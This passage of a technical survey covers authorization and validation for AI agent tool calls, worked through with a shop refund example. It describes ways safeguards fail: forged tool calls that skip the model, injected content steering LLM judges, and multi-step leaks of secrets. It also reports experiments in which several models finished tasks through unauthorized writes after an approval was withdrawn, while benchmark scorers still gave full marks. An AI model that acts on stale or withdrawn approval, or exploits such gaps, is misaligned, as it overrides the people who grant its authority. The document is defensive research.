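*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) examines a gate that uses declarations to decide which tools an agent can see. False declarations could make the gate expose a dangerous tool, and false claims about what a tool needs and does mattered more than a false risk rating. The gate first selects tools that help achieve the goal and only then checks their risk, so a tool that appears irrelevant stays hidden even if its risk rating is wrong.

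Their defence, ContractGuard, compares each declaration with a signed reference copy and restores any field that differs. It also checks the tool's output for undeclared effects. In a simulation with 100 tools, the complete defence blocked every false declaration the researchers modelled and didn't reduce performance when the declarations were accurate. Tests with six commercially hosted or open-weight models gave the same result for the two types of attack they covered.

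The defence fails if an attacker can replace the reference copy. A signature doesn't show that a declaration is accurate, so someone has to compare the declaration with the tool's code or behaviour before signing it. The check on output happens after the tool has run, so it can't reverse a payment or recall an email, but it can keep an undeclared effect from influencing the gate's later decisions.

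A builder can rely less on declarations by limiting what each tool can do. A file-search tool with read-only access can't change a folder's permissions, regardless of its description.

### Wrong changes and refused work

An allowed effect may still be wrong for the task. If a customer is due $10 for a scratched lid, a $30 refund is within the shop's limit for the order but overpays by $20. The limit reduces the possible loss but doesn't determine the right amount. Similarly, 35 authorized changes in CXI's code benchmark failed their tasks.

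Santos-Grueiro also examined the final state of 40 representative tasks that had passed all of CXI's checks. Only 29 met their requirements without further review. The other 11 had problems such as install hooks that needed review or missing regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A host can run the existing tests on the changed copy before committing it, but someone still has to decide whether those tests cover what the user wanted.

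The opposite error occurs when a validator rejects a useful change because it can't establish the change's effect. ShellPlan's lower completion rate and SkillEffect's short list of supported computations both reflect this problem. A specific reason for the rejection can help the agent find a permitted alternative, which is how CAPER is meant to work.

The host can also ask a person to decide, but frequent requests may turn approval into a habit. Wu and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. A reviewer is more likely to notice a mistake if the prompt shows the computed change, such as "total refunds on order 4021 will rise from $50 to $80", instead of the raw call.

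## Stale approvals, repeated calls and combined effects

A shop can refund too much even when an effect-bounding validator has computed a refund's effect correctly, because another refund may go through between the check and the payment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The same delay can let an agent act on an approval that someone has withdrawn. A call can also run twice, and several calls that each pass the check can together have an unacceptable effect.

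### Two refunds at once

The customer has already received $50 of the $80 back. Suppose they write twice about the order, and two copies of the support agent, A and B, each propose a $30 refund at the same moment.

| Step | What happens | Total refunded afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's validator reads a total of $50 | $50 |
| 2 | B's validator reads a total of $50 | $50 |
| 3 | Both accept, since 50 + 30 ≤ 80 | $50 |
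| 4 | A's refund runs | $80 |
| 5 | B's refund runs | $110 |

Each verdict was correct for the total the validator had read. Reading the total again just before paying would shorten the time between check and payment, but both validators could still reread it before either refund ran.

The host can close the gap by checking the limit and claiming the money in one atomic step, meaning that no other operation can come between the two. To do this, it records the money set aside for refunds in progress. If *H* is that amount, the shop's rule becomes *R* + *H* + *a* ≤ *P*, and one database statement can enforce it:

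```sql
UPDATE orders
SET reserved = reserved + 30
WHERE id = 4021 AND refunded + reserved + 30 <= paid
```

The two refunds then proceed as follows:

1. A's statement finds that 50 + 0 + 30 = 80, which is within the limit, and reserves $30.
2. The database makes B's statement wait, then tests its condition against the new values. Since 50 + 30 + 30 = 110, the statement changes nothing and the host rejects B's call.
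3. The host sends A's refund to the payment service.
4. If the payment succeeds, the host moves the $30 from `reserved` to `refunded` in one transaction. If the service refuses the payment, the host releases the reservation.
5. If no reply arrives, the host keeps the reservation until it finds out whether the money moved.

Another common method gives each record a version number and rejects a write if the record has changed since the agent read it. This would also stop B's refund, but it would stop one of two simultaneous $10 refunds too, even though together they would bring the total to only $70. In cloud tests for *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sixteen workers at a time tried to update the same record. One write succeeded in each burst, and the other fifteen failed the version check. Version numbers suit records where any change might matter, but a reservation is more precise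 when the rule concerns a total.

### Approvals that no longer hold

Suppose a manager approves a refund and withdraws the approval while the agent is still preparing the call. The order itself hasn't changed, so a check of the order's version or remaining balance will still pass.

Few papers have studied such gaps in agents, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two. In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks. They combined rewritten prompts, monitoring of external state and fused tools, and the vulnerability rate fell from 12% to 8%. This modest improvement suggests that shortening the gap leaves much of the problem in place.

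Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* instead puts the deciding check inside the sink. Its rule, commit-time authorization, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect when the sink makes the effect permanent. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must hold at that moment | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and names this exact effect | The manager has not withdrawn approval for $30 on order 4021 |
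| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still current | The total refunded is still $50 |
| Dependency | Any required earlier step has finished | The warehouse has confirmed the return |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The order, amount and operation are the same |
| Eligibility | The route to the sink is still valid | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

The grant and binding are compulsory, and the policy decides whether an effect needs the other three.

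All the evidence has to belong to the same justification. Suppose Maria approves the refund when the order record is at version 7. The warehouse then updates the record to version 8, and Tom approves the refund based on version 8 but later withdraws his approval. Maria's approval is still live and version 8 is current, so a validator that checks those facts separately will accept the refund. Commit-time authorization rejects it because the two facts come from different approvals, and no live approval covers version 8. If Tom had not withdrawn his approval, it would be enough by itself, even though Maria's is out of date.

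A sink that holds both the approvals and the orders can check everything under one lock. If a separate service holds the approvals, that service issues a single-use, short-lived permit for the exact effect. The sink marks the permit as used in the same transaction as the write. If a manager withdraws approval after the service has issued the permit, the permit may still allow the write. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk, but the permit may expire before a busy system can use it. With sixteen workers updating separate records on cloud servers, about 96% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds.

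#### What agents do after a change

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for three agent products in which an approval failed to cover what the product did. In five, the approval remained in force after a change in circumstances, such as an edit to an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the executed action went beyond the approved one. Thirteen concern a single product, so the set doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

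In a larger experiment, five models worked on 18 service tasks. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the test software withdrew the approval or altered one of its conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents without a protected sink completed the task through an unauthorized effect.

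| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. Without a signal, the agents could not see some of the changes, so not every failure was the model's mistake. The notice helped every model. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

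A notice doesn't help if the approval changes after the model's last turn. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it, but its approval component doesn't recheck the approval or the outside facts when the call runs. In 23 test runs, it applied 28 writes that had lost authorization while waiting. With this recheck added, the host refused all 28.

A second check outside the sink was also insufficient. In tests with separate approval and ticket services, it caught withdrawals made before it ran but missed every withdrawal made between the check and the write. The protected sink stopped those writes too. The sink scored perfectly because the scoring applied the same rule it did, so the tests provide little evidence about policies that omit an important fact.

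Ordinary measures of success can miss unauthorized changes. In three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, four of the models made such changes in every unprotected run where approval was withdrawn late. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

The extra check took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorizer, and the complete path took about 50 milliseconds. False blocks may be a bigger problem than the delay. One test policy tied each approval to the version of the whole record, so an edit to a field the task never used invalidated the approval. Tying the approval to only the relevant facts avoids this, but someone has to identify those facts.

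### Calls that repeat

Suppose the customer is due $10 for a scratched lid. The payment service sends the money, but its reply gets lost and the agent tries again. Each refund is within the limit, and together they bring the total to only $70. The order number and amount are valid each time, but the shop owed the customer only one payment.

CXI can stop the second payment by requiring separate authorization for the call itself. This authorization is an invocation capability, a record that permits a particular action within a set budget, limits retries, fixes the action's place in any sequence and has an expiry time. The gate considers what influenced the decision to make the call, so an email can't cause an extra retry just because it contains a valid order number. Santos-Grueiro found that, in 34 constructed cases, the gate stopped all 25 unauthorized calls and accepted the other nine.

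For the scratched lid, the process would run as follows:

1. Trusted code issues a capability for one refund on the ticket.
2. The gate checks the arguments and the effect, and records the exact action in a manifest.
3. A ledger marks the capability as spent on that manifest and returns a lease, which is permission to execute. This step is atomic, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.
4. The host sends the refund only if it has the lease.
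5. If the agent tries again, the ledger finds the capability already spent. It either recognizes a retry of the same action or rejects the attempt.

Santos-Grueiro tested the ledger on 10 fault cases with 29 attempts to spend a capability. The ledger rejected 19 attempts and recognized two as retries. The other eight were presumably legitimate first uses. The ledger admitted no action twice, and no outside effect occurred twice. Further tests with simultaneous attempts and crashes also produced no double spending.

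These results don't guarantee that an outside service will act exactly once. If the host crashes after sending the refund but before receiving a reply, the ledger shows that the capability has been used, but not whether the customer received the money. The customer could be refunded twice if the host sends the request again, or not at all if it doesn't.

The host can resend a request safely if the payment service accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result. The host must store the request and its key before sending, so both survive a crash. Alternatively, the ledger and the sink can share one transaction, which is possible for the shop's own database but rarely for a bank. CXI's tests assumed that the code connecting the host to the sink handled repeats correctly. If a service ignores the key or deletes it too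 soon, the host must check the service's records for the payment before retrying.

A single-use capability also offers little protection if the host issues a new one whenever the agent asks. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that using up one token does not stop a fresh token from authorizing the same action. The issuer needs a lasting record of each action and how many times it may occur. For the shop, that record should identify the complaint as well as the order and amount, because a customer with two scratched lids may be due two identical refunds.

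### Calls that no model proposed

A host may also run a well-formed call that never came from the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported such flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. Researchers presented the flaws in August 2026, after the companies had issued fixes. The software treated data formatted as a tool call as if a model had produced it, so a tool could run without a model turn and bypass any safeguard in the prompt or the model.

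AWS's managed service now rejects tool calls supplied by the person or program that contacts the agent. AWS also tells developers using its open-source Strands library to build the conversation history from their own application's data. Google's software rejects function calls in users' messages. Before acting on a person's confirmation, it also checks that the tool and arguments match the original call. Vercel's software requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the exact tool name and input in the model's output.

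Checking the arguments alone would not have fixed these flaws, because a forged call can contain a real order number and a permitted amount. Confirming that the model proposed the call is not enough either, since someone who can write to the model's context can induce it to propose one. Vercel's authorization establishes that the model proposed the call, while CXI's capability establishes that the policy permits it.

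### Permitted steps that disclose a secret

Suppose the support agent is allowed to read the staff's private notes about a customer and to email that customer. It needs both permissions for its work, but together they allow it to send the notes to the customer. A validator that checks only the email has no record of what the agent read earlier. Searching the email for the notes' exact words would miss a summary of them.

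Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported in July 2026 that Novee Security had found agent workflows in which individually acceptable steps together disclosed secrets. The researcher, Elad Meged, recommends that each later stage recheck whether its input can be trusted. For the support agent, the email step would need data showing that its text came from private notes.

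Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that keeps this history and delays outside effects until it has checked the whole task. In their main example, an agent investigates a service outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for software), summarizes the failures, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the team. Cordon handles the task as a single transaction:

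1. It links each new result to the earlier results that influenced it, so the message leads back through the summary to the logs.
2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read but other programs can't.
3. It places messages and other outside actions in an outbox without sending them.
4. It checks the links, file changes, pending actions and permissions together against the current policy.
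5. If everything passes, it applies the changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the pending actions.

Chen and colleagues express the condition for committing a transaction *T* as follows:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>*t*</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *C*<sub>*t*</sub> contains the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outside effects, which must still be pending, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. One validity rule forbids any path from secret data to an unauthorized destination. A summary of the logs counts as derived from the secret even if it omits the key. The rule catches disclosures that a text search would miss, but it can also hold up a harmless summary.

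#### Tests and costs

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk. Without a defence, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Strategies modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before any harm, missed 26 and detected five too late. Cordon stopped all 45.

The comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers built the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps and adapted the competing strategies themselves. A system that rejected everything would also have scored 45, but tests on ordinary tasks help rule out that explanation. The agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, a standard benchmark, and 100% either way on a subset of another, Terminal-Bench. The researchers treat the τ-bench difference as measurement variation.

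Waiting for approval added most of the delay. When a person approved every request, 45 in total, the average time for the 45 risky workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting risky actions reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because it ended some workflows early, which wouldn't happen with a harmless task. Apart from approvals, Cordon's processing took between 22% and 23% of the running time. The prototype also copies the working files before running a command, so a large project takes longer to start.

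While an action is held back, the agent also can't use its result. If the support agent must email the customer a payment reference, it can't finish the email while the refund is still in the outbox. The host would have to check and release the refund first, then treat the email as a separate step. If the email then fails its check, the refund can no longer be rolled back automatically.

Outside actions released from the outbox can still succeed or fail separately. The payment service may accept a refund while the mail server rejects the message about it. Cordon records which actions it has sent and uses idempotency keys to avoid repeating them after a crash. If it's unclear whether an earlier attempt succeeded, Cordon leaves the action for audit or a compensating step, such as a corrected message.

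Cordon's protection covers only tools whose effects it can observe and control. Cordon also starts a new transaction for each task, so it may not detect an effect that builds up over many tasks. For example, a customer could receive a permitted $10 refund on each of thirty orders. To limit the monthly total, the shop needs a lasting record for that customer and has to reserve each refund against it, as it does for a single order.

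## Language models as argument checkers

The shop's support agent also writes emails. Code can check that the recipient is the customer on the ticket, but it has no database of acceptable email bodies to check against and can't calculate what a customer will take an email to promise. Web search queries raise the same problem, because a harmless query and one that reveals a customer's address are both short strings.

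Other arguments depend on what someone meant. Suppose an employee tells the agent to refund "the one that arrived broken", and the customer bought a coffee grinder and a lamp. Both order numbers exist and belong to the customer, and both refunds are within the limit, so choosing between them requires reading the conversation.

Some designers therefore add a second language model, often called a judge, which reads the proposed argument with some of its context and gives a verdict.

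### How a value reaches the call

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on individual arguments. Two, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are general language models: Qwen3 (4B and 8B parameters), Qwen3.8 (27B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B). Each judge received the context, the argument's description and the proposed value, then returned a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the value was to be correct.

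The researchers grouped the values by the path each had taken into the call. The examples here apply their groups to the refund agent.

| Path | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Conversation text or tool output that the judge can see | The customer's message contains "4021" |
| History-only | Earlier text missing from the judge's input | The order number is near the end of a long list that the host has shortened |
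| Format | Earlier text in another form | The customer writes "3 October" and the tool receives 2026-10-03 |
| Default | The tool's schema | Nobody mentions a currency, so the agent uses dollars |
| No source | No matching text | The customer asks for half of $80 and the agent enters 40 |

The values came from three benchmarks: FC-RewardBench (single requests), ComplexFuncBench (long tool outputs) and FinTrace (financial queries). On the last two, the judges received only the most recent steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool output. To save space, deployed agents often shorten their context in a similar way.

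For each judge and benchmark, the researchers chose a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of all correct values. They then compared the paths:

Gap(*p*) = *A*(visible) − *A*(*p*)

Here *A*(*p*) is the share of correct values on path *p* that the judge accepts. The researchers call the difference the derivation gap.

On ComplexFuncBench, the gap for history-only values ranged from 56 to 81 percentage points across judges. Mistral had the largest gap. Since no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, it must have accepted fewer than one in five of these correct values.

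In FC-RewardBench, the four judges the researchers studied most closely accepted only 51% to 66% of correct defaults, compared with 80% to 87% of correct visible values. Missing text makes a value hard to confirm, but it doesn't explain this gap, because the default was in the schema the judges read and the researchers had removed nothing. Defaults were also no less likely to be correct (77%, compared with 75% of visible values). In FinTrace, however, only 45% of values without a source were correct, so the judges' tendency to reject them was partly reasonable.

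A larger model did not remove the gap. The table gives it in percentage points for the three Qwen judges.

| Correct values | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3.8, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-only, ComplexFuncBench | 76.8 | 74.9 | 57.1 |
| Default, FC-RewardBench | 21.3 | 14.4 | 36.0 |
| No source, FinTrace | 23.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |

The largest model did better on history-only values and worse on the other two groups. It also belongs to a newer generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers tested no frontier models as judges.

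### A visible wrong value and a hidden right one

To find out what the judges relied on, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value out of each of 257 requests and into a list of eight entries returned by an earlier tool call. The request identified the right entry by one of its attributes. In one version, that entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other, it came last, past the 1,000-character limit, so the judge could see a wrong entry but not the right one.

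They measured the judges with AUROC, the probability that a correct value receives a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The four judges scored between 92% and 99.9% when the right entry was visible, but between 40% and 49% when it was hidden. When the correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, they scored between 27% and 40%. A judge that rated both values equally for lack of information would have scored 50%, but these judges usually gave the visible wrong value the higher score.

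Giving the judge the full history solved this problem, and all three judges tested that way scored at least 98%. But on ComplexFuncBench, the full history did not help with correct values that matched no text, and it made two of the three judges worse.

### Stating the expected value

Ma and colleagues use the term "reference" for text that states what a value should be. In their system, DEREF, a separate model (Qwen3.8-27B) writes the reference before the judge decides. It reads the full history and the tool's schema but not the proposed value. The reference is at most three sentences long and either gives the expected value and its source or explains that the context doesn't determine the value. The judge then reads the reference along with its usual shortened input.

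With the reference, all four judges scored at least 98% on the requests with a hidden source, and their scores rose by 1 to 22 points on all three benchmarks. The reference helps because the judge only has to compare two values instead of working one out. Extra reasoning by the judge helped less than the reference did. On ComplexFuncBench with the full history, Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.3% when it reasoned before answering and 96.0% when it had a reference and answered immediately.

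The reason given in a reference matters when the value alone leaves a question open. For 142 correct defaults, a line that only restated the schema's default changed acceptance by at most six percentage points. A reference explaining why the default applied, for example that the user had named no organization, raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%. When a reference stated a definite value, the rest of its text made little difference.

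A judge that relies on a reference will also rely on it when it is wrong. The researchers replaced the correct value in references with a wrong one and left the other words unchanged. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. In one case, the user wanted an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The altered reference gave the time as 15:00 but still quoted the user's words, and all four judges accepted 15:00 and rejected 17:00. Only 14 of 749 altered references made all four judges accept the wrong value and reject the correct one, but the example shows that a judge may follow the stated value even when the reason given for it contradicts it.

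The shop therefore has to trust the reference's writer. In DEREF, the writer reads tool outputs, which can include writable context, so an attacker might influence the reference and, through it, the judge. The benchmarks don't test for such attacks, because their wrong values came from models' mistakes or automatic edits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge.

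The writer should also write the reference without seeing the proposed value. On ComplexFuncBench, showing the writer a wrong value increased the share of references that agreed with that value from 1.1% to 6.6%.

If the expected value comes from the shop's own database, the attacker can't alter it, but ordinary code can usually make the comparison. A judge is more useful when the comparison isn't exact, such as when checking whether an email correctly describes the shop's written refund policy.

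### A second opinion in a simulator

After applying its schema rules, Gecko has a model check whether each value fits the tool's description. Zhang and colleagues give this model the tool's schema, the user's task and the proposed arguments. If the model objects, the agent only has to try again in the simulator. Gecko later gives the successful plan to an agent that makes the real calls, so the model's verdict never directly authorizes a real call.

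With three different models in this role, Gecko caught between 63% and 71% of semantic errors and accepted every correct argument. These models seem less likely to reject correct values than the judges in the DEREF study, but their task was also easier. The test used single requests, and the models had to decide only whether a value fitted its description. For example, another customer's order number would still fit the description of `order_id`.

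Gecko's 1.5-point gain on longer tasks came from the schema rules and the model together, so the model's own share is unknown.

### A judge for undecided calls

Agent-Sentry's judge reviews each call that the classifier and the allowlist leave undecided. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported source of each argument, a few earlier calls, and short excerpts from any untrusted sources that supplied a value. It is instructed to treat the excerpts as data and to look for passages that give the agent orders. It may allow or block the call, but it can't overturn a decision by an earlier layer.

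For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the judge can approve an account number that isn't on the allowlist, because the user asked for the payment and the file looks like an ordinary bill. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge may approve a convincing false invoice for the same reasons.

The judge settled 3.1% of decisions when paired with the machine-learning classifier and 31.0% when paired with the hand-designed detectors. The table shows results for the judge paired with the classifier and for the judge alone.

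| Configuration | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| First two layers, decided runs only | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Judge alone, tuned prompt | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Judge alone, untuned prompt | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Smaller judge alone, untuned prompt | 70.5% | 81.6% |

The second row leaves out the runs that needed a judge, so the difference between the first two rows does not measure the judge's contribution. The third row is the best evidence here for model-based checking. A single model with a tuned prompt allowed more legitimate runs than the full system and blocked nearly as many attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model missed about a quarter of the attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal regard the tuned result as a favourable case and keep the judge for what the other layers leave undecided.

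When Agent-Sentry finds the proposed value in a source, it shows the judge the text around it. These excerpts may mislead the judge, since an excerpt chosen because it contains the value will always seem to support it. Ma and colleagues tried similar excerpts with 59 wrong values, and three of their four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them. The fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two. Agent-Sentry asks its judge a different question, so these rates may not carry over.

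### Model answers inside fixed rules

ActGov gives the model the narrower job of filling in some of the facts that ActGov's written rules use. The model reads the task, the history and the proposed call, then chooses each answer from a fixed list. The choices for an argument's origin include a target the user named, untrusted injected content and "unknown".

A model helps produce nine of the 64 facts in ActGov's catalogue. It supplies four, such as an argument's origin and its role, and code derives the other five from those four. Eight of the 19 rules rely on at least one of these nine facts, so the model affects a larger share of the rules than of the facts.

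Every rule in the catalogue denies a call, escalates it or asks for approval, but a wrong answer from the model can still make ActGov less strict by keeping a rule from applying. One rule denies a call if its target comes from injected content, so it won't stop a call whose target the model has wrongly labelled as the user's own. Another forbids reading a bank balance after a payment unless the model finds that the task requires it, so a mistaken finding exempts the call from the rule.

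Zhang and colleagues did not run ActGov without the model's answers or measure how often those answers were wrong, so it is unclear whether its test results come from the model or the rules.

### When a verdict may permit a call

Ordinary code gives the same answer for the same input and records, and a reviewer can read the rule behind a rejection. But somebody has to write the rule in advance. If nobody can write a rule for what "the broken one" means, the code must either reject every such request or skip the check.

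A language model judge can handle requests that nobody anticipated, but its verdict is harder to explain and may change with the wording of the prompt. Repeating the same input causes fewer problems. When Ma and colleagues sent Jev 500 inputs a second time, 497 scores stayed on the same side of 0.5. More seriously, the judge has to read text an attacker may have written, while a database lookup only searches for a match to that text.

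How much these errors matter depends on how the host combines the judge's verdict with the code's. Let *D* mean that the code accepts a call and *M* that the judge does. If the host requires *D* ∧ *M*, the judge can block calls that the code accepts, but it can't admit one that the code rejects, such as a refund over the limit. If the host requires only *D* ∨ *M*, one wrong approval from the judge is enough to let through a call that the code rejects.

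Tightening the checks can still block too much legitimate work. If a judge accepts 95% of correct values and its errors are independent, it will accept every argument in only about 74% of correct calls with six arguments. On ComplexFuncBench, judging a call by its lowest-scoring argument worked no better than asking about the whole call, probably because that argument was often correct but had a source the judge couldn't see. The host should therefore ask the judge only about arguments that code can't verify, and send doubtful ones to a person instead of rejecting them.

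If the host would otherwise reject undecided calls, Agent-Sentry's third layer makes the check more permissive by letting some of them through. That may be justified when code still limits the worst outcome and the builder has measured the judge's errors on the same kind of call, including under attack. The shop could let a judge approve queries to its own product catalogue, where a bad query only returns bad results, but it shouldn't let a judge approve a supplier's new bank account just because the invoice looks normal.

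Code can check little in the body of an email beyond length and format, so a language model can judge the text, but only to block emails the agent would otherwise send. The recipient still comes from the ticket. If the model rejects the draft or returns no result, the host can hold the draft for a member of staff.

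## Auditing validators: test counts and scope gaps

The shop now has validators for order numbers, refund amounts and email recipients. Any of them may accept a call the shop meant to block or reject one it meant to allow, so an audit has to look for both errors.

A false block is a call that the policy is meant to permit but the validators reject. A scope gap is a class of values, destinations or effects that the validators accept but the policy is not meant to permit. This definition of a scope gap is not from Santos-Grueiro's preprint, which lists scope gaps among the findings of CXI's policy audit but doesn't define them.

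An auditor can run *V* because it is code. *I* is usually only partly written down, so much of the work is asking the people who approve refunds what they meant.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor should start with the sinks, because a list of validators won't include a sink that nobody protected.

1. List every sink and every route to it. The payment service may receive refunds from the agent, the staff's refund page, a nightly retry job and an old script. The auditor tries each route without the gate's permission.
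2. Classify every argument as protected, effect-bearing or plain data. CXI rejects a call that contains an unclassified field, so an oversight causes a false block instead of a gap.
3. Record each validator's class and the argument its result may fill.
4. Count the legitimate cases that the validator must accept and the negative tests it must reject.
5. Probe the validator with inputs that the tests don't cover.
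6. Classify each gap and grade it by the harm it could cause.

Part of the shop's audit sheet might look like this:

| Argument | Role | Validator | Must accept | Must reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` in `refund` | Protected | Trusted lookup | The grinder's order, which is on the ticket | The same customer's lamp order |
| `amount` in `refund` | Protected | Effect-bounding | $30, after refunds of $50 on an $80 order | $31 on the same order |
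| `reason` in `refund` | Plain data | Syntactic | "late" | Any text that is not on the list |
| `recipient` in `send_email` | Protected | Trusted lookup | The address on the customer's account | An address that appears only in an email |
| `text` in `edit_note` | Plain data, unless another program acts on it | Syntactic | A short delivery note | A note over the length limit |

An auditor can use the validator's class to decide where to probe. For a syntactic validator, the auditor looks for unwanted values that the pattern accepts. For a trusted lookup, the auditor finds out who can change the record and how old the validator's copy of it may be. For an effect-bounding validator, the auditor compares the predicted change with what the sink does, including any triggers and webhooks.

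A gap can concern the value, the destination or the effect. If the validator accepts the lamp's order number on a ticket about the grinder, the value is wrong. If the host passes an order number validated for `refund` to `cancel`, the destination is wrong. If a permitted refund also makes the warehouse cancel a replacement, the validator has missed an effect.

The grade should reflect the worst outcome that the other controls still allow. A validator that ignores earlier refunds has a serious gap if it is the only protection. The gap is less serious if the database also enforces the limit, but the auditor should then test the database constraint too.

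### CXI's policy audit

The preprint gives two tallies for its policy audit, one where it discusses validators and one where it discusses the work needed to write policies.

| Item | Validator tally | Policy-work tally |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | 20 | 24 |
| Tests | 134 | 141 |
| Types of typed release | 20, in 21 places | Not given |
| Fields | Not given | 149 |
| Protected fields | Not given | 85 |
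| Typed-release fields | Not given | 20 |
| Opaque fields, which carry untrusted text as data | Not given | 29 |
| Effect-bearing payloads | Not given | 19 |

The preprint doesn't explain why one tally has four more sinks and seven more tests. Adding the tallies together would be wrong, because they probably cover many of the same policies.

The protected, typed-release and opaque fields add up to 134, which leaves 15 of the 149 fields without a stated category. Some of these may be effect-bearing payloads, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't say whether the 19 effect-bearing payloads form a separate category or overlap with the others. A reader would have to recount the fields from the preprint's artifact, whose listed contents include policy files, field classifications and negative tests.

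The audit produced 18 findings, nine of high severity and nine of medium. The preprint lists six kinds of problem but doesn't give how many findings fall under each or explain how the author graded severity. The cases below are illustrations, not findings from the audit.

| Kind of finding | Illustrative case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing effect-bearing payload | The policy treats a build file as ordinary text, but the build system runs commands from it | Validate the change that the file would make to the build |
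| Over-broad opaque slot | A comment field meant for quotations also accepts commands to the ticket system | Disable those commands for the agent's account |
| Missing destination scope | An order number validated for `refund` can also fill `cancel` | Name one destination in the release |
| Natural-language approval | The gate accepts "the manager has agreed" from an email | Require an entry in the approval system |
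| Unmarked re-entry | A second agent reads a comment and treats it as trusted | Mark the comment as writable context |
| Validator scope gap | The refund validator checks the cap but ignores earlier refunds | Check the total after the proposed refund |

Only the last case is a mistake in a validator's own rule. (Under the wider definition above, the missing destination is also a scope gap.) Most of the other problems are in the policy around the validators, so testing the existing validators more thoroughly may not reveal them. For example, if the policy treats a build file as plain text, no validator checks the file's effect, so there is no test that could fail.

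The final version of the audit records no unclassified findings and no remaining problem that should block use of the evaluated policies. Santos-Grueiro wrote both the policies and the audit, and says that policies written by others still need their own review.

### What a test count leaves out

The 134 tests average 6.7 for each of the 20 release types. Suppose an auditor tests every type against six faults: a malformed value, a well-formed value that the policy excludes, the wrong source, the wrong destination, an outdated snapshot and a different action. This gives 20 × 6 = 120 combinations.

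If spread evenly, 134 tests would be enough to cover every combination. If they all used malformed values, they would cover at most 20 combinations and leave at least 100 untested. The preprint doesn't break the tests down by release type or fault, or give the number of negative tests, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. An auditor can publish the grid, listing the tests for each combination or the reason it doesn't apply.

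A negative test can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop tests a $200 refund on an order with $30 left to refund. The shop's $60 cap rejects it, so the test passes even if the validator fails to count earlier refunds. A $45 refund is a better test because it is under the cap, so only the rule about the total can reject it. Ideally, a negative test differs from a legitimate call in one respect and checks which rule caused the rejection.

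A policy can score perfectly on ordinary tests and still have a gap. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a small policy that restricted where a coding agent could write and which services it could contact. The policy allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all six prohibited ones, but it also allowed two actions that the researchers had labelled as blind spots. One sent a sensitive line to an approved service, which the policy allowed because its rule checked the service's name but not the content.

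### What a run of passes can establish

Statistics can put a limit on a validator's error rate if the tests are a random sample. Suppose a tester draws *n* cases at random from the calls an agent will make, and the validator handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

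(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

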